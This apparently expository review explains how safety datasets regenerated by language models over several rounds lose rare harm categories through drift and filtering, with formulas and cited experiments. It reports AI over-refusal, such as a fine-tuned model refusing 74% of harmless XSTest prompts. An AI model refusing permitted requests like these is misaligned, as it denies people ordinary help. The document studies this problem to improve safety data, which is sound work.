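# Loss of rare harms from safety data that language models regenerate over several rounds

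## Safety data written by language models, and what model collapse means

A safety dataset is a collection of examples used to train a language model to refuse harmful requests, or to train a separate classifier to detect them. Language models now write many of these examples, and developers often build a new dataset from an old one. Each time they do, uncommon examples may become rarer or disappear, and these can include all the examples of a particular kind of harm. A model trained on the new dataset may then answer requests it should refuse.

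Researchers mostly call this process model collapse. They have studied it in ordinary text, images and mathematical models far more than in safety data, so much of the argument that it affects safety data is an inference from those settings.

### What a safety dataset contains

Each example in refusal training pairs a harmful request with the answer the model should give. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual collection of training data, includes a small dataset of these examples. Team members wrote the harmful prompts, and a language model wrote the safe responses.

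A classifier, often called a guardrail model, runs alongside the main model and marks requests or responses as safe or unsafe, so its training examples carry labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier trained on more than 1.19 million labelled examples, a mix of human-annotated and synthetic (model-written) data. Many datasets also record a harm category, such as fraud or self-harm. The classifier in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) returns only a yes-or-no verdict, but its developers sorted 35,013 unsafe training examples into 14 harm categories to balance the data and test each topic separately.

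Harmless examples also matter, especially those that look harmful. The Qwen Team pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier does not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Without such examples, a model can develop over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) measures how often a model avoids unsafe answers to harmful prompts and how often it avoids refusing harmless ones, then averages the two for an overall score.

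Developers usually generate safety data with language models to save money. Mazza and Levi (2026) note in *BARRED* that a custom classifier needs a large amount of labelled data, which is expensive to collect. Another reason is that human-written safety data is scarce in some languages. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey, lists model-written collections of offensive Korean and of toxic prompts in 22 Indic languages.

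### A harm that is both rare and subtle

Suppose a safety dataset holds 10,000 prompts, and ten of them concern people who covertly control a partner through shared accounts, for example by reading the partner's messages on a synced tablet or tracking their phone through a family plan.

This harm is rare in the dataset, making up only 0.1% of the prompts. Such rarity can result simply from how people divide the subject into categories. The Qwen Team's safety policy has nine categories, including violence, personally identifiable information and unethical acts. None of them names control within a relationship, so someone who wrote seed prompts one category at a time could cover all nine without thinking of it.

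The harm is also subtle, meaning that it is hard to recognize from an individual prompt. "How do I see my wife's location on our family plan?" could come from a worried husband or a controlling one, and it is worded like an ordinary technical support question. Most of what would make the request harmful, mainly the wife's lack of consent, is not in the text.

Rarity and subtlety do not always occur together. A request for the synthesis of an obscure nerve agent may be rare, yet any annotator would recognise it. A phishing email that imitates a routine bank notice is subtle, but a dataset might contain thousands of fraud examples. Chance alone can remove a rare harm, while a subtle one can disappear from a category with many examples if the generator writes only blatant cases or the filter misjudges the subtle ones. In practice, the two properties may well occur together. The Qwen Team reports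 that "controversial" examples, whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, were limited in number in both the human-annotated and the synthetic portions of its safety data.

### One round of generation

A round is one cycle in which a language model, called the generator, writes new examples from old ones. A round usually begins with seed data that people wrote or checked. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), experts write the seeds, and the developers place a few of them in a prompt for one new query about a stated harm. Further steps vary the concept and the style. In *Fence* (2026), the generator receives both seeds and a written definition of what the guardrail should do.

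*SingGuard-NSFA* (SingGuard Team, Ant Group, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the steps that follow. The team built training data for a classifier that protects AI agents (systems that run code and use tools) from threats such as data theft. Its taxonomy (a structured list of harm categories) has 185 fine-grained variants, 160 of which concern user queries. In the first pass, the team used no seeds. It gave the definition of each variant to 74 open-source models and asked each model for pairs of one risky example and one harmless look-alike. This took up to 11,840 prompts for queries alone.

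Models with safety training rarely write unsafe responses, even when prompted to. The Qwen Team therefore generated them with base models, which have not had that training.

To filter the generated examples, the SingGuard pipeline has another model label each one and discards any example on which the generator and the annotator disagree about whether it is risky. It then removes malformed text and near-duplicates. Mazza and Levi send their candidates to a panel of model judges. If the judges do not agree on the intended label, the generator rewrites the example to address their objections, and the system drops it after a fixed number of failures. In *Fence*, a second model tries to tell synthetic examples from real ones, and its stated reasons are added to the generator's prompt to guide later examples.

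The accepted examples can then serve as seeds. The SingGuard Team took at most one accepted risky example for each combination of generator and variant, showed these examples to the generators, and collected a second batch. It kept about 1,000 examples per variant from this batch, balanced across generators, and then filtered again. It merged the two batches, translated them, had a larger model recheck every label, and trained the classifier on what remained.

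The finished query data are uneven, with 174,701 examples of sensitive information stealing and 13,477 of resource abuse, probably partly because some headings contain more variants than others. Resource abuse, the smallest heading, kept nearly the same share between passes, making up about 1.5% of the data descended from the first pass and 1.4% of the data descended from the second. Dangerous operations and tool abuse, a larger heading, fell from 9.5% to 7.3%. These figures come from real safety data, but they cover only one reuse of the output, with seeds drawn separately from each variant. A developer who instead drew seeds at random from the hypothetical 10,000 prompts could easily begin the next round with none of the ten about partner control.

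### Fixed and retrained generators

Reusing a generator's output can mean putting it in the prompt as new examples, which leaves the generator unchanged, or training the generator on it.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard method for generating data with a fixed model, though they used it for general instructions rather than safety data. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, they showed GPT-3, an early large language model, six human-written instructions and two generated ones from the pool and asked for more. They added a new instruction only if its word overlap with every existing one, measured by ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. GPT-3 did not change between steps, and every prompt continued to include examples from the original human-written set. The Qwen Team applied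 the same framework to safety, with seed prompts for each category of a fine-grained taxonomy.

When the generator is retrained each round, the data from one round affects the next through the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a sequence in which a first model learns from real data and produces a synthetic dataset, a second model learns from that dataset and produces another, and so on. Wang and colleagues carried out part of this loop when they fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on the instructions it had written. They would have completed the loop if they had used the fine-tuned model to write the next pool of instructions.

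Retraining the generator between rounds can make a lost harm harder to recover. If the ten partner-control prompts drop out of a fixed generator's pool, the generator can still write such prompts, and a developer who notices the gap can ask for them. A generator retrained for several rounds on data without such prompts may be less likely to produce them, even on request.

With either kind of generator, each round's data can replace the previous round's (replacement) or be added to all earlier data (accumulation). Accumulation generally limits the damage. The *Self-Instruct* pool and the merged SingGuard batches are both examples of accumulation.

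### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of the retrained loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution, meaning its low-probability content. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. In the hypothetical dataset, early collapse would remove the partner-control prompts but leave fraud and weapons well represented, so the data might look healthy on casual inspection. Late collapse would leave a few kinds of request repeated many times, which would be easy to notice.

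Model collapse can be confused with mode collapse and with forgetting during fine-tuning. Mode collapse means that a single model's output is narrow, which can happen without any recursive training. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that forgetting occurs when training on a new task overwrites what a model learned from an earlier one. Researchers use "model collapse" loosely even in work on safety data. Mazza and Levi, for example, apply it to synthetic datasets that fail to capture the variety of their subject, with no repeated training involved.

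Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error. A finite sample may miss things, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may be imperfect. They write the data for the next round as a mixture:

pₙ₊₁ = α·mₙ₊₁ + β·pₙ + γ·p₀

Here m is the output of the newly trained model, pₙ is the previous round's data distribution, p₀ is the original one, and the three weights sum to 1. The proofs set β and γ to zero, so that only new output remains. That is replacement in its purest form. (The article first printed the condition as α = γ = 0, under which no new output would enter at all; Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put it right.)

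Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse in this setting, even if every model reproduces its training data's distribution perfectly. A kind of content with a probability below 1 in M will appear, on average, less than once in a sample of M examples. Once a round contains none of it, later rounds cannot bring it back. If the process continues indefinitely, every example ends up being the same item. The proof covers only the limit of infinitely many rounds, so how soon a category of ten in 10,000 would vanish has to be calculated separately.

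Shumailov and colleagues also ran an experiment on ordinary text, in which they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard text dataset called wikitext2. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real data lowered it from 115 to 34. When no original data was retained, the later models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's words. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation, one prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

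Researchers disagree about how far this experiment supports early collapse. Over the generations, the models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, as one would expect if rare content were declining. But the five-way beam search used for decoding favours probable continuations anyway and may account for some of that shift. The later models also began to produce strings that the first would never have produced. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the earlier preprint of this work and concluded that its language-model results show invented content appearing, not real tail data disappearing. These are two of the eight definitions of model collapse they found in 28 papers. If they are right, this work's support for the loss of rare content comes more from the mathematics than from the language-model experiment.

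Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many of the alarming results assume replacement, whereas developers who train large models on web text do not discard all their earlier data. A later theoretical paper, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that even a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its sources are stable. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues regard the threat to the tails as real, and Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups. The objection about replacement is also weaker for safety data than for web text, because safety datasets are smaller and a team that rewrites its content policy has an ordinary reason to replace the whole set with a regenerated one.

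## How a rare harm category disappears by chance

A rare harm category can disappear from a regenerated dataset even if the generator matches the distribution of its training data perfectly and every filter treats all topics alike. Each round is a finite sample, which may happen to contain no examples of a rare category. Geneticists call this kind of change drift. In a small population, a rare gene variant may die out because the few individuals who carried it happened not to pass it on. In a safety dataset, drift is a change in a harm category's share caused only by random sampling. It differs from selection, in which generators produce too many or too few examples of a category, or filters accept them at a different rate from other examples.

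The mathematics of drift is well established, and researchers have tested it on novels, encyclopedia text, handwritten digits and artificial sequences. They have calculated how it would affect harm categories but have not yet measured the effect.

### The chance of absence in a single round

Call the category's share p, and let the generator write N examples. If the examples are independent draws, each misses the category with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all N miss it is

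P(absent) = (1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−Np)

The approximation is good when p is small, so the chance that a category is absent from a round depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of its examples in that round. In the hypothetical dataset of 10,000 prompts, the ten about covert control of a partner have p = 0.001. The chance that the next round contains no prompts on this topic is about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000. A category with three prompts has a 5% chance of vanishing, and one with a single prompt has a 37% chance.

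Ten examples therefore look safe to a developer who considers only one round, but the next round will usually not contain exactly ten. The count has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so seven would be unremarkable. A generator trained on a round with seven learns a share of 0.07%, and the round after that will contain seven on average, with no tendency to return to ten. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that drift does not change the expected share from one round to the next.

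A count of three can recover to twelve, but a count of zero stays at zero, because a model that learns only from a sample without partner-control prompts estimates their share as 0/N. Riis shows that a category holding k of M places eventually dies out with probability 1 − k/M and otherwise takes over the whole dataset. For the ten prompts, the probability of dying out is 99.9%. This figure doesn't include how many rounds the loss takes, which is what matters in practice.

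### Loss over ten rounds

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the timing for full replacement, where each model learns only from the previous model's output. The derivation is easiest if the size of each round varies randomly around N, so that the category's count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. A category with c examples then has a chance of exp(−c) of disappearing in the next round. To find the chance over two rounds, one averages exp(−X) over all the counts X that the first round might produce. The result is exp(−c(1 − 1/e)), which is the one-round formula with c multiplied by 0.632. Each further round changes the multiplier by the same rule:

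P(survival to round k) = 1 − exp(−c·gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

The multiplier is 0.632 at the second round, 0.469 at the third, 0.312 at the fifth and 0.172 at the tenth. If every round has exactly N examples, the formula gives a lower bound on the chance of survival, and Suresh and colleagues prove an upper bound. For a category that starts with ten examples in 10,000, the chance of loss within ten rounds is therefore between 16.8% and 17.9%.

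The table applies the formula to categories of four sizes.

| Examples at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% |

A detailed taxonomy has many small categories, so an 18% risk of losing each one makes it likely that some will disappear. If twenty categories start with ten examples each, a developer should expect to lose three or four of them in ten rounds. The chance that all twenty survive is about 2%, and the chance that at least one has disappeared is over 50% by the fifth round.

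The size of the dataset affects the risk only through c. A category with ten examples has the same 18% risk in a dataset of a million as in one of 10,000, so adding common kinds of fraud to a dataset does not make partner control less likely to disappear. A category's share of the data can therefore mislead. Drift endangers a category with 0.1% of the data in a dataset of 10,000, where it has ten examples, but not in a dataset of a million, where it has a thousand.

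A small step anywhere in the process can also cause most of the loss. Suppose a developer generates one round of only 1,000 examples before returning to 10,000. That round will contain one partner-control prompt on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none. Choosing seeds carries a similar risk because it also keeps only a small sample. If the developer picks 500 of the 10,000 prompts at random to guide the next round, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten partner-control prompts will be among them. Nobody can tell from the size of the finished dataset whether an earlier step was this small.

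Suresh and colleagues present their result as reassuring. The time needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred, and they conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases may last for a very large number of rounds. The table is consistent with this, but it also shows that rare categories can disappear quickly. A category with one example has at least an even chance of being lost by the second round, a category with three by the eighth, and a category with ten by about the 27th. A category with 10,000 examples would last for tens of thousands of rounds.

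### Words that vanish from regenerated text

Two sets of experiments show the same process in ordinary text. Both use n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the preceding few words in the training text. Suresh and colleagues fitted these models to Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, generated a million tokens per round, and counted how many distinct tokens survived. Their formula strictly applies only to the simplest model, which ignores context, but it also matched the counts for models that use longer contexts.

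Riis ran a similar loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and on texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. Riis trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on each text and used it to generate new text. The new text then replaced a quarter, a half or all of the old, and the next model was trained on the result. After 12 rounds, Riis measured how much of the original vocabulary and how many of the original three-word sequences still occurred at least once.

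| Text | Length in words | Vocabulary left, 25% replaced | Vocabulary left, 50% replaced | Vocabulary left, all replaced | Three-word sequences left, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 4,013,000 | 86.0% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Austen | 601,000 | 84.7% | 81.9% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Darwin | 356,000 | 82.5% | 80.8% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

Full replacement removed more than half of each vocabulary. The Doyle collection is 11 times as long as the Darwin collection but kept only slightly more of its words. This fits the point about counts, because a long text also contains many words that occur only once or twice. The formula of Suresh and colleagues gives a word that occurs once an 86% chance of disappearing over 12 full replacements, compared with about 5% for a word that occurs 20 times.

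Three-word sequences disappeared faster because each is rarer than the words in it. Variants within a harm category would likewise disappear faster than the category itself. If three of the ten partner-control prompts involve tracking a phone through a family plan, that variant has a 60% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, compared with 18% for the whole category.

Drift can remove errors as well as useful rare content. In a pilot experiment, Riis inserted unusual spellings into the Austen text, and repeated resampling reduced them but also removed rare, correct words. Mislabelled or garbled examples in a safety dataset should also become less common, so the data's overall quality could appear to improve as rare harms disappear.

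The results for partial replacement are harder to interpret. Riis proves that if a developer replaces a randomly chosen fraction α of the text each round, the variance that drift adds per round is α(2 − α) times its value under full replacement. Replacing half should therefore slow drift by only a quarter, so 12 such rounds should do about as much damage as nine full replacements. But in the experiments, half replacement left more than 80% of the vocabulary, possibly because the program kept the same stretch of original text every time and so permanently protected the words in it. In the theorem, every part of the text is eventually replaced, so partial replacement delays a category's loss but doesn't make it less likely in the end.

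These experiments are good evidence that drift removes rare items from real text. They are weaker evidence of how fast a language model would lose those items, because the trigram models assign zero probability to any word they have not seen.

### Total collapse takes much longer

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that collapse through resampling is too slow to matter. They studied the same simple process, in which each round draws from the previous round's proportions. They report that the expected number of rounds before only one kind of item remains is proportional to the number of draws per round multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy is higher when the data are spread over more categories. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

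With 10,000 examples per round, a category with ten examples can disappear within tens of rounds. Total collapse, in which only one category remains, would take thousands of rounds because the large categories must disappear too. It is no threat to safety data, since few developers are likely to run more than a handful of rounds.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, measured the gap more directly by asking when the first of many categories disappears. By treating each share as a continuous random walk, they obtained a simple expression for the chance that a given category has gone by round t:

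P(lost by round t) ≈ exp(−2Np/t)

Np is the category's initial count. The formula agrees with the recursion of Suresh and colleagues over many rounds, where gₖ approaches 2/k, but gives somewhat low values over a few rounds. For ten examples and ten rounds, it gives 13.5% instead of 18%.

In a simulation with 100 categories and a million draws per round, Benati and colleagues found that the first category disappeared after an average of 45.6 rounds, compared with a predicted 46.4. Suresh and colleagues, who also used a million draws per round in their Wikipedia experiment, estimated that it would take on the order of a million rounds to guarantee total collapse. Total collapse can therefore take more than 10,000 times as many rounds as the first loss.

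A measure of overall variety would barely change when the first categories disappear. One such measure is the chance that two randomly chosen examples belong to different categories. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that, under pure drift, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, where N is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, it would fall by 0.1% over ten rounds, while a developer who started with twenty small categories would probably have lost three or four of them.

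Researchers disagree about the timescale partly because they define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues identified eight definitions, which fall into three families. Some concern a model's average error on real data, others concern distortion of the data's distribution, and one concerns how performance scales with more data. The loss of a rare harm is a case of disappearing tail data, which belongs to the second family. It can happen while average error stays almost constant, because the category contributes so little to the average.

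Schaeffer and colleagues cite proofs that average error stays bounded when developers keep old data. They know of no work connecting the other meanings of collapse to assumptions about whether data accumulate. They expect some real tail data to be lost but consider it unclear how much and how quickly, so the argument about trillions of models does not settle what happens to rare content.

### Reinvention by a pretrained generator

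A stronger objection to the table is that a language model can bring a category back after its count reaches zero. Pretraining, the model's initial training on a very large body of text, probably included material about jealous partners, synced tablets and family phone plans. The model may therefore write a partner-control prompt even if its latest training data contain none.

How much reinvention helps depends on its rate. If the generator produces such a prompt once in every 100,000 attempts after the category has gone, a round of 10,000 will contain 0.1 reinvented prompts on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. Over ten rounds, the category has a 63% chance of reappearing at least once, but usually as a single example, which has a 37% chance of vanishing again in the next round. With reinvention added to the multipliers of Suresh and colleagues,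 the chance that the dataset contains no partner-control prompt ten rounds after the loss is about 68%.

If the generator produced an example of the lost category once in 1,000 attempts, it would restore about ten examples every round, and drift would hardly matter. At once in a million, the category would stay absent for a hundred rounds on average. The strength of the objection therefore depends on this rate, which a developer would have to measure for each generator and each harm.

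The rate is probably higher for harms that the developer defines in the prompt, as the SingGuard Team did, than for a harm such as partner control, which may have no heading in the policy. The rate may also fall from round to round if the developer retrains the generator.

A reinvented example may not be a good substitute for a lost one. The trigram models that Riis used could sometimes reproduce a three-word sequence that had disappeared from the text by falling back on shorter contexts, but their writing became more generic. A language model works differently, but it might also recreate the most obvious version of a harm, such as a request for spyware, and omit the ordinary-sounding question about a family plan.

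### How real pipelines depart from the assumptions

The table assumes independent draws, a model that fits its data exactly, and full replacement. Real pipelines break all three assumptions, in some ways that speed up the loss and others that slow it down.

Draws are often not independent because a generator writes several variations on each seed. Suppose it chooses 2,000 seeds at random from the previous round and writes five prompts from each. The dataset still has 10,000 prompts, but the category now depends on an average of two seeds instead of ten independent draws, and close paraphrases of the same seed do little to reduce drift. The category's chance of disappearing within ten rounds rises from 18% to 71%.

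Quotas also break independence, but they lower the risk of loss. If a developer requires 1,000 examples for every category, none of those categories can drift to zero, though subtopics within them still can. For example, partner control might account for ten of the 1,000 examples under a broader heading such as harassment. If the developer draws those 1,000 without regard to subtopic, partner control faces much the same 18% risk of disappearing as before.

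The effect of inexact fitting depends on the model. Benati and colleagues found that a small neural network followed the drift formula closely. The network learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states, and they retrained it each round on 100,000 of its own samples. Over 100 repetitions, the first state took an average of 311 rounds to disappear, presumably because even the rarest state began with at least 100 examples. They conclude that resampling noise determines when states disappear, regardless of the model's architecture, but they tested only one kind of network on this task.

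Gilestro compared several kinds of model and found departures from drift in both directions. Two networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than drift would predict because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. A network that generates images of handwritten digits lost variety faster because it concentrated on its most common outputs. It started with 30 kinds of digit, some of them rare, and within 15 rounds without real data it produced only one.

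Language models also generate sequences and give every possible text some probability, which suggests that they lose rare harms more slowly. But developers often set them to favour likely words when writing data, which should speed up the loss. Gilestro reproduced the image network's behaviour by giving the drift model a temperature setting that concentrates probability on common items. It is an open question which effect is larger when a language model generates safety data.

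Full replacement is the assumption that most exaggerates the danger. If a developer accumulates data instead, the ten original prompts stay in the dataset. The category's share of the data still drifts, but less each round, because every new batch is a smaller part of the total. With equal batches of 10,000, the share would typically settle within about 25% of its starting value. A developer who accumulates data but trains each model on a random subset can still miss the category in one round, although the next subset may include it again. New human-written examples can bring back a category even after it has reached zero.

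Drift also tends to move a large category's share only slightly, so a bigger shift suggests another cause. In the SingGuard data, for example, the share of dangerous operations and tool abuse fell by 2.2 percentage points between the two passes. Chance would typically move that share by about 0.3 points, even if only the first pass's 11,840 prompts are counted as independent draws, so something other than drift must have caused the fall, such as the quotas, the generators or the filters.

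## How refusals and filters remove the same harms in every round

Selection changes a harm category's share when the pipeline generates or accepts that category's examples at a different rate from others. This may have happened to dangerous operations and tool abuse in the SingGuard data. Unlike drift, which is random, selection shrinks the same categories each time if a developer uses the same generator and filter in every round.

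The mathematics of selection is simple, and researchers have observed its effects over many rounds in images and reasoning problems. In safety data, they have measured unequal losses and dropped prompts only within a single round, so the claim that these losses accumulate in safety datasets is an inference.

### How a small difference compounds

Suppose a category has share p, and the pipeline accepts a fraction a of its examples and a fraction b of all others. Its share after one round is

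p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the category's share divided by the share of everything else:

new odds = old odds × a/b

After k rounds, the pipeline has multiplied the odds by (a/b)^k. The acceptance rates affect this result only through their ratio, so a pipeline that accepts 7% of one category and 9% of the rest changes the shares as much as one that accepts 70% and 90%, provided the developer generates enough candidates to fill the dataset.

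If a category makes up 1% of the data and is accepted 70% of the time, while the rest is accepted 90% of the time, each round multiplies the odds that an example belongs to that category by 0.78. The category's share falls to about 0.29% after five rounds and 0.08% after ten. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, its count falls from 100 to 29 and then to eight.

A larger dataset weakens drift but not selection, which cuts the category's share by the same proportion at any dataset size. At this ratio, 100 examples would fall to one in about 18 rounds, and 10,000 examples would take about 37. Making the dataset a hundred times larger therefore roughly doubles how long the category lasts, whereas under drift alone it would last about a hundred times longer.

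Selection and drift also reinforce each other. If the pipeline accepts the ten partner-control prompts 70% of the time and other prompts 90% of the time, the chance that the partner-control category disappears within ten rounds rises from 18% under drift alone to 74%. Drift alone would almost never remove a category with 100 examples within 20 rounds, but at these acceptance rates the chance is 79%.

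### Where a pipeline selects

A generator with safety training may refuse to write a harmful prompt, probably more often for some harms than for others. A developer who keeps generating until the dataset is full then replaces the missing prompts with ones the model will write. A compliant model can distort the data in the opposite way. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, at first had too few refusals because an early Mistral model answered many of the harmful queries. To correct this, it added 5,200 examples in which another model refused or redirected such queries.

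Filters reject ambiguous examples more often than clear ones, especially if they keep only examples on which two models agree. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, give a rare breakdown of rejections by type of prompt. They generated 12,175 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about "attacks" in election campaigns. They then removed any prompt that WildGuard, a safety classifier, classified as harmful, and any that the model they were training did not answer. These filters kept 98.2% of the prompts overall, including all 95 about historical events but only 96.3% of the 1,080 political metaphors. If those rates held for ten rounds, political metaphors would lose about a fifth of their share of the data. The category would shrink even if the rejected prompts really were harmful, as some may have been.

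Deduplication can raise or lower a rare harm's share of the data. The pipeline in *Safety for Whom?* compared each new political prompt with earlier ones that had the same subtopic and intention. It rejected prompts that were too similar and abandoned a slot after three failed attempts to replace one. A narrow harm that people can phrase in only a few ways will reach that limit sooner than a broad one. But if a developer deduplicates the whole dataset, common categories may lose more because they contain more near-duplicates.

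Refusal training also requires an acceptable refusal for each harmful prompt. Developers often discard the prompts for which the model fails to produce one.

The ratios from all these steps multiply, so a loss that looks small to a developer checking any one step can become large over several rounds. If a category passes each of four steps 95% as often as other categories do, its size relative to them falls by 19% in one round and by 87% over ten.

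### Prompts without an acceptable refusal

López-Ávila and colleagues measured how many prompts the refusal step can remove. They wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Their pipeline divided politics into subtopics and specific intentions, then wrote harmful prompts in the voices of 38 personas. They gave Qwen3-8B each prompt with an instruction to refuse it and used WildGuard to check whether the model refused.

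With one attempt per prompt ("single-shot generation" in the paper), 8,009 of the 40,293 prompts (19.88%) produced no accepted refusal and dropped out. The researchers suggest these may be the hardest examples. They may also be the most useful for training, since the model failed to refuse them even when instructed to.

The paper describes three repairs:

- *Escalate* retries each failed prompt, first with the same instruction and then with a stronger one. It left 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal.
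- *Graft* gives each failed prompt a general refusal taken from an accepted example. This is cheap, but it assumes that the same refusal suits different harmful requests.
- *Escalate+Graft* retries first and grafts refusals onto whatever still fails.

The researchers did not record how many prompts each stage of retrying recovered, and they do not claim that any of the methods produces the best final model.

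The overall drop rate does not measure how much selection occurred. Losing 19.88% of the prompts would leave every category's share unchanged if the failures were spread evenly. But if the 79 failures that remained after *Escalate* all fell in one category, they could remove about a fifth of a category with 400 prompts, or all of a category with 79. A developer needs to count failures by subtopic to tell these cases apart.

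After four training passes through the *Escalate* data, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political test prompts, up from 9.47%. The effect also transferred to other subjects. Across three general benchmarks of harmful requests, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. The researchers conclude they cannot separate the safety gain from this rise, so the transfer is weak evidence that training on one harm makes up for the absence of another.

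Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers reduced over-refusal, and the reduction was larger when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers itself and WildGuard checked them than when the answers came from an outside dataset. With single-shot data, over-refusal on XSTest was 5.2% with Qwen3-8B's own answers and 15.2% with the outside ones. With *Graft*, the figures were 4.4% and 25.2%. In both cases, the rate of unsafe responses rose modestly.

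The team also wrote pairs of prompts about the same event, one asking for facts and the other for persuasion or propaganda. When they added the harmless half of these pairs to the single-shot data, refusals of similar harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the harmful counterparts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. A filter that removes harmless look-alikes could therefore also do damage, by making the model refuse more harmless prompts.

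Most of these results come from one model and one random seed. The researchers repeated three of the training recipes with a second seed, and over-refusal on XSTest differed between seeds by up to eight percentage points, far less than the rise to 74%.

The experiment covers one topic and one round, so it cannot show whether the same prompts would drop out again. They probably would if the developer kept the same generator and built each new set of prompts from the surviving ones. If the newly trained model became the next generator, fewer prompts might fail, because that model refuses much more readily.

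Evidence that the losses compound comes from reasoning problems. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) studied four models that trained repeatedly on their own correct answers. A question that a model never answered correctly in a round added nothing to that round's training data. The data narrowed with each round, which held back performance on hard questions. Supplying a reference solution for each failed question rebalanced the data and improved the results. This resembles *Graft*, except that each solution was written for its own question.

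### Why one fixed reward narrows the output

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when a model retrains only on selected outputs, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model produces K candidates, and a selection rule keeps one, favouring candidates with a higher reward r, a score for how desirable an output is. The next model learns from the outputs that were kept. When K is large, the probability of an output x changes as follows:

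pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the current outputs)

As in the earlier odds formula, each round multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Acceptance rates of 70% and 90% correspond to a reward difference of only 0.25.

Because the reward is fixed, an output that scores slightly below the best receives the same penalty in every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero, so only outputs with the highest available reward remain. The proof assumes that each model fits its training data exactly.

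They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed towards producing only aeroplanes. The second reward, the classifier's confidence in its answer whatever the class, was not meant to favour any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal. A safety filter that keeps only examples with a confident label could have a similar effect on harm categories.

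When real images made up two-thirds of the training mix, the class shares stayed roughly equal. A smaller proportion of reference data also stops a category from vanishing, but the category's share may settle at a low level. In the 70% and 90% example, if one-tenth of every round is reference data containing the category at its original 1%, its share settles at about a third of 1%. Real data may offer less protection when an adversary influences which outputs are kept. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount did not protect an image model in that case.

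The reward may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose preferences shift as they see more of a model's output. It proves that if all the training data are curated model output, an output with an early advantage eventually takes over. With enough reference data, the process settles into the same stable mix from any starting point. A developer who retrains a safety filter on the examples it has accepted may create a similar feedback loop.

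### What several rewards can preserve

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that selecting outputs with several rewards can keep a model from ending up with a single kind of output. In the paper's process, each selection uses the first of two rewards with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If the rewards favour clearly different outputs, the model settles into a mixture in which a share of about q is the kind the first reward favours.

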